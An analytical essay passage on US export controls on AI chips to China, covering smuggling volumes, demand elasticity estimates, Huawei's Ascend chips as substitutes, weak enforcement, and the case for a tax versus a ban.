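The price of a B300 server in China rose to about 5.5 times its earlier level in a year. If demand had stayed the same, the number sold would have fallen to 43% of its earlier level at a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, or to 8% at −1.5. But demand grew quickly, and if buyers wanted three times as many servers at any given price, sales would have risen by 28% at an elasticity of −0.5 and fallen by 77% at −1.5. The price increase alone is therefore not enough to tell whether deliveries rose or fell.

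Traders said that supply was shrinking, and Epoch AI wrote in April that the disruption of several large smuggling operations might reduce the flow. But smugglers were still trying. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers in June and another 30 on 15 October, and linked the second seizure to a suspected syndicate behind five attempted shipments, according to Outlook India. If smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2025, mostly in eight-GPU servers, the two seizures equalled about one day's deliveries at that rate. Seizures on this scale would reduce the flow mainly by scaring off suppliers and shippers.

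Reduced supply could also have caused a fall in deliveries. When a manufacturer refuses doubtful orders, middlemen have fewer servers to sell, and the price rises until enough buyers give up. If demand is inelastic, even a small shortage raises the price a lot. With an elasticity of −0.5 and unchanged demand, 20% fewer servers would raise the price by 56%.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

Companies that can't afford diverted chips can buy Chinese ones, mainly from Huawei. ChinaTalk attributes about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese-made H100-equivalents to Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) puts Chinese makers' share of China's AI server market at 41% in 2025 and Nvidia's at 55%, down from about 95% in 2022. The article is weak evidence for exact shares, but ChinaTalk's figures also imply that Chinese chips supply about half the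 computing power in China.

These numbers overstate how well Chinese factories have replaced Nvidia. According to CNAS, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made two to three million processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei, enough for at least 750,000 Ascend 910Cs, which is more than ChinaTalk's total count. CNAS said in June 2025 that TSMC was under investigation over this work. Comparing peak speeds also favours Huawei, because they don't reflect the quality of its software or how much of that speed a customer can use.

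Chinese chips are hardest to substitute for banned ones in training. CNAS estimated in 2025 that the best banned chip trained models two to three times as fast as the best Chinese one. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still ran most of its models' work on Western hardware. An analyst quoted in HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* said that top-level AI work no longer required Nvidia's chips, but that training on Chinese ones usually took more time and engineering.

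Leading Chinese laboratories seem to have kept using American chips despite export controls. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the published weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of Chinese models. He found signs that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 were trained on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. His method can't show where the chips were, so the companies may have rented them abroad. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* reports that in 2025 some Chinese engineers carried hard drives full of training data to other countries to use American chips there, partly because smuggling had become harder.

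Jensen Huang argues that export controls speed up the growth of Chinese competitors. A company that can't get Nvidia's chips has to adapt its software to Huawei's, and its payments help Huawei develop better chips. SemiAnalysis makes a similar argument and proposes letting Chinese companies rent chips from trusted providers abroad under American supervision. In September 2026, Huawei said its next AI chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. This fits Huang's argument, though Huawei may have had other reasons to hurry.

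Huang's proposed remedy of selling China more American chips is less convincing. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, conclude that allowing H200 sales helps Chinese companies train leading models in the short term but doesn't seem to weaken China's drive to replace American technology. The Chinese government itself then restricted H200 imports. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* attributes this policy to a wish to promote Chinese chips.

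Higher prices for diverted chips probably help Huawei, but in 2026 its sales were limited more by how many chips it could make than by a lack of customers. The extra demand therefore mostly raises its profits now and can increase its production only later.

### Whether raising costs counts as success

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, describes the aim of the controls as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time. By that standard, controls can succeed even if many chips get through. The CNAS researchers roughly agree. They think smuggling has significantly undermined the controls, but that the controls still constrain Chinese companies and better enforcement would constrain them more.

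There is a good case that enforcement was weak. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers could spend over fifteen times as much on their operations as the Bureau of Industry and Security could on enforcing the chip controls. The bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. CNAS calculated that a proposed budget increase of about $120 million a year would pay for itself if it led to penalties for 2,100 diverted H100s. It also proposed checking each chip's rough location by measuring how quickly the chip can exchange signals with trusted servers. Honest owners could pass this check automatically, but a front company that had sent its chips to China would fail.

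Enforcement in other countries may be harder to improve. Malaysia has said it lacks specific laws to stop the re-export of chips, according to The Rakyat Post, though it has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian customers.

Chatham House argues that export controls alone will largely fail, partly because smuggling is profitable and hard to stop. It also says that AI progress depends less and less on raw computing power, since developers can improve their algorithms, and that countries benefit from using AI widely as well as from building the best model. Its main example is DeepSeek. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) had already made the point about algorithms using Hunyuan-Large, a leading open model at the time, which Tencent trained on H20s that it could buy lawfully.

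But these examples don't show what a company can do without good chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which CNAS says were only 10% to 30% less capable than the versions sold elsewhere. More efficient software also helps companies with more chips, so it doesn't close the gap by itself. CNAS argues that DeepSeek's models would have been better with better hardware, and Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Chatham House's argument is stronger for everyday uses of AI, where small models are often good enough, than for training the most capable models.

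Some economists object that a ban mainly enriches middlemen. The wider the gap between Chinese and foreign prices, the more people will try to evade the controls. Becker, Murphy and Grossman showed that a tax on a legal good can sometimes reduce consumption more than the best enforcement of a ban, and the government collects the money instead of smugglers. The 25% fee on H200 sales is such a tax, and it would raise $10.8 billion on two million chips sold at $27,000 each, including the fee.

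This argument is strongest if waste is the main concern. American officials who want to limit Chinese computing power may not care that Chinese buyers overpay, since money that goes to a middleman can't buy more chips. A tax also has to be high to have much effect. At elasticities between −0.5 and −1.5, a 25% increase in price reduces purchases by 11% to 28%. At an elasticity of −1, the tax would have to double the price to halve purchases. If smugglers could supply the same chips for less than the taxed price, buyers would have a reason to go back to them.
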